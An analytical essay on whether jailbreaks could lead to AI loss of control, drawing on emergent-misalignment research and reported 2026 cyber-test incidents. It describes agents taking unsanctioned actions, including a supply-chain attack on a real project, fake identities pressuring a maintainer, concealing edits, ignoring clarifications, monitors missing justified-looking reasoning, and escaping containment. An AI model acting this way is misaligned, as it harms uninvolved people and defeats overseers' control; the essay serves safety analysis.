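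In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, but only because of a few narrow problems, and it was not broadly malicious. One of those problems was serious, because the model suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised it. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model became about as broadly misaligned as a safety-trained model fine-tuned on the same advice. In a separate experiment that used rewards instead of example answers, helpful-only models became more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Safety training may therefore give some protection, depending on how the later training works.

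### Could a prompt have the same effect?

All of these models had been retrained, whereas an ordinary jailbreak does not change a model's weights. There are still two reasons to think a prompt could sometimes do more than remove refusals.

Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in retrained models. The same pattern was strongly active during jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that misalignment training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas. Strengthening a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

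This is suggestive, but the pattern may be active during a jailbreak only because the prompt describes an unpleasant character. It doesn't follow that a jailbroken agent would start harming people while doing a routine task such as bookkeeping.

The other, more direct reason is that a prompt can cause broad misalignment without retraining. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Afonin and colleagues that placed bad examples in the prompt. The rates of misalignment were between 2% and 17% for examples about medicine and security, and zero for insecure code. However, the prompts contained bad examples rather than typical jailbreaks.

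Emergent misalignment is also less general than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, which is worrying because the most capable models tend to be large. In most cases the misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task, so stopping training early avoided it in 5 of 7 cases while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code.

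The measurements are rough, too. The original model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A model that flatters its users could get the same score as one that talks about seizing power, though only the second has much to do with loss of control, and talking about seizing power doesn't show that a model is able to do it.

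### The test that attacked a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence of agents taking harmful steps that nobody requested. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most that the models could do.

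Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

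The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

This was not a jailbreak, because AISI had permission to turn the classifiers off and nobody used a prompt to get past a refusal. The user wanted a harmless exercise completed and the agent came up with the attack, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user wants something harmful and the system resists.

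A successful jailbreak can leave a model in much the same condition as one running without safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cyber classifiers as designed to block unsanctioned activity, and they may do so whether the idea came from the user or the agent. If a security tester gets past a classifier because it keeps blocking legitimate work, the tester may also have removed the safeguard that would have stopped the agent from attacking a stranger. This is the most realistic version of the loss-of-control argument, and it doesn't require the jailbreak to change the model's character.

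Anthropic also gives its invited customers Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the test conditions were less unusual than they sound.

### Did the agent know?

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack, with every tool and website simulated. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real.

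With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to do the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. Its errors always favored carrying on, a pattern Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they had no access to the training data and their evidence for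 the cause is indirect.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish its assignment, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated the test from AISI's other systems. However, an agent can become hard to control without trying to escape. If it ignores a limit that gets in the way of its task, it might resist a shutdown for the same reason. The three runs that continued despite "DO NOT ATTACK" make this more plausible, although ignoring a line in a summary is much easier than preventing a person from switching off the machine.

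### Models that need no jailbreak

One objection is that a model inclined to get out of control may not need a jailbreak. AISI's larger follow-up test supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, again without a jailbreak and with cyber classifiers off.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | Main reason given for not doing so |
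|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

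Mythos 5 already attacked in 60% of runs, so a jailbreak could have raised that rate by at most 40 percentage points. For that model, better training would do far more good than better protection against jailbreaks.

The objection is much weaker for the models near the bottom of the table. If Opus 5.5 holds back because its training taught it that such attacks are wrong, a jailbreak that weakened the effect of this training could make attacks much more likely. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but its result is less reassuring because it mostly held back when an attack looked impractical, and a more capable model might find a way to carry one out.

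Some of the percentages may also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended), while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test.

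Researchers could use AISI's scenarios to test the argument directly. They could run Opus 5.5 through the same 100 challenges with and without a jailbreak, keep the assigned task harmless, and count the attacks that nobody requested. If the rate of these attacks stayed near zero with the jailbreak, the second premise would look weak for that model. If it jumped to 30%, there would be good reason to take the argument much more seriously.

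### Whether people could stop it

The strongest objection is that a jailbreak affects only the model. It doesn't give the agent new passwords or disable the monitoring or the off switch. In July, AISI terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and no agent resisted. The third and fourth premises were false in this case, even though the agents were skilled at hacking and had open access to the internet.

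But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, three days before the alert on July 28, and a delay that long makes being able to stop an agent in an hour much less useful. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and noticed the activity only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

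In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says other incidents in 2026 had the same weakness, a lack of monitoring. None of them required a jailbreak. Tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident, while OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. The OpenAI case is the most relevant to the third premise because it shows that technical barriers can fail too.

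Monitoring can also miss an agent that has wrongly concluded that its actions are acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified. A monitor that checks what the agent does, such as contacting an outside server, would be harder to mislead this way.

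It is hard to say how often agents behave like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four serious incidents, or roughly one in 120 million. That rate is only partly reassuring, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had a hard hacking task and an open internet connection, and it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five, according to figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

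People who jailbreak agents at home are unlikely to have a security team watching outgoing traffic. They may also have given the agent their own passwords and permission to run any command. If the model is hosted, the provider can still detect the activity and cut off access, so a lasting loss of control is unlikely, though the agent could do a lot of damage first. If the model is open-weight, the user may be the only person able to notice, and if the agent has copied itself to other machines, turning off the user's computer won't stop the copies.
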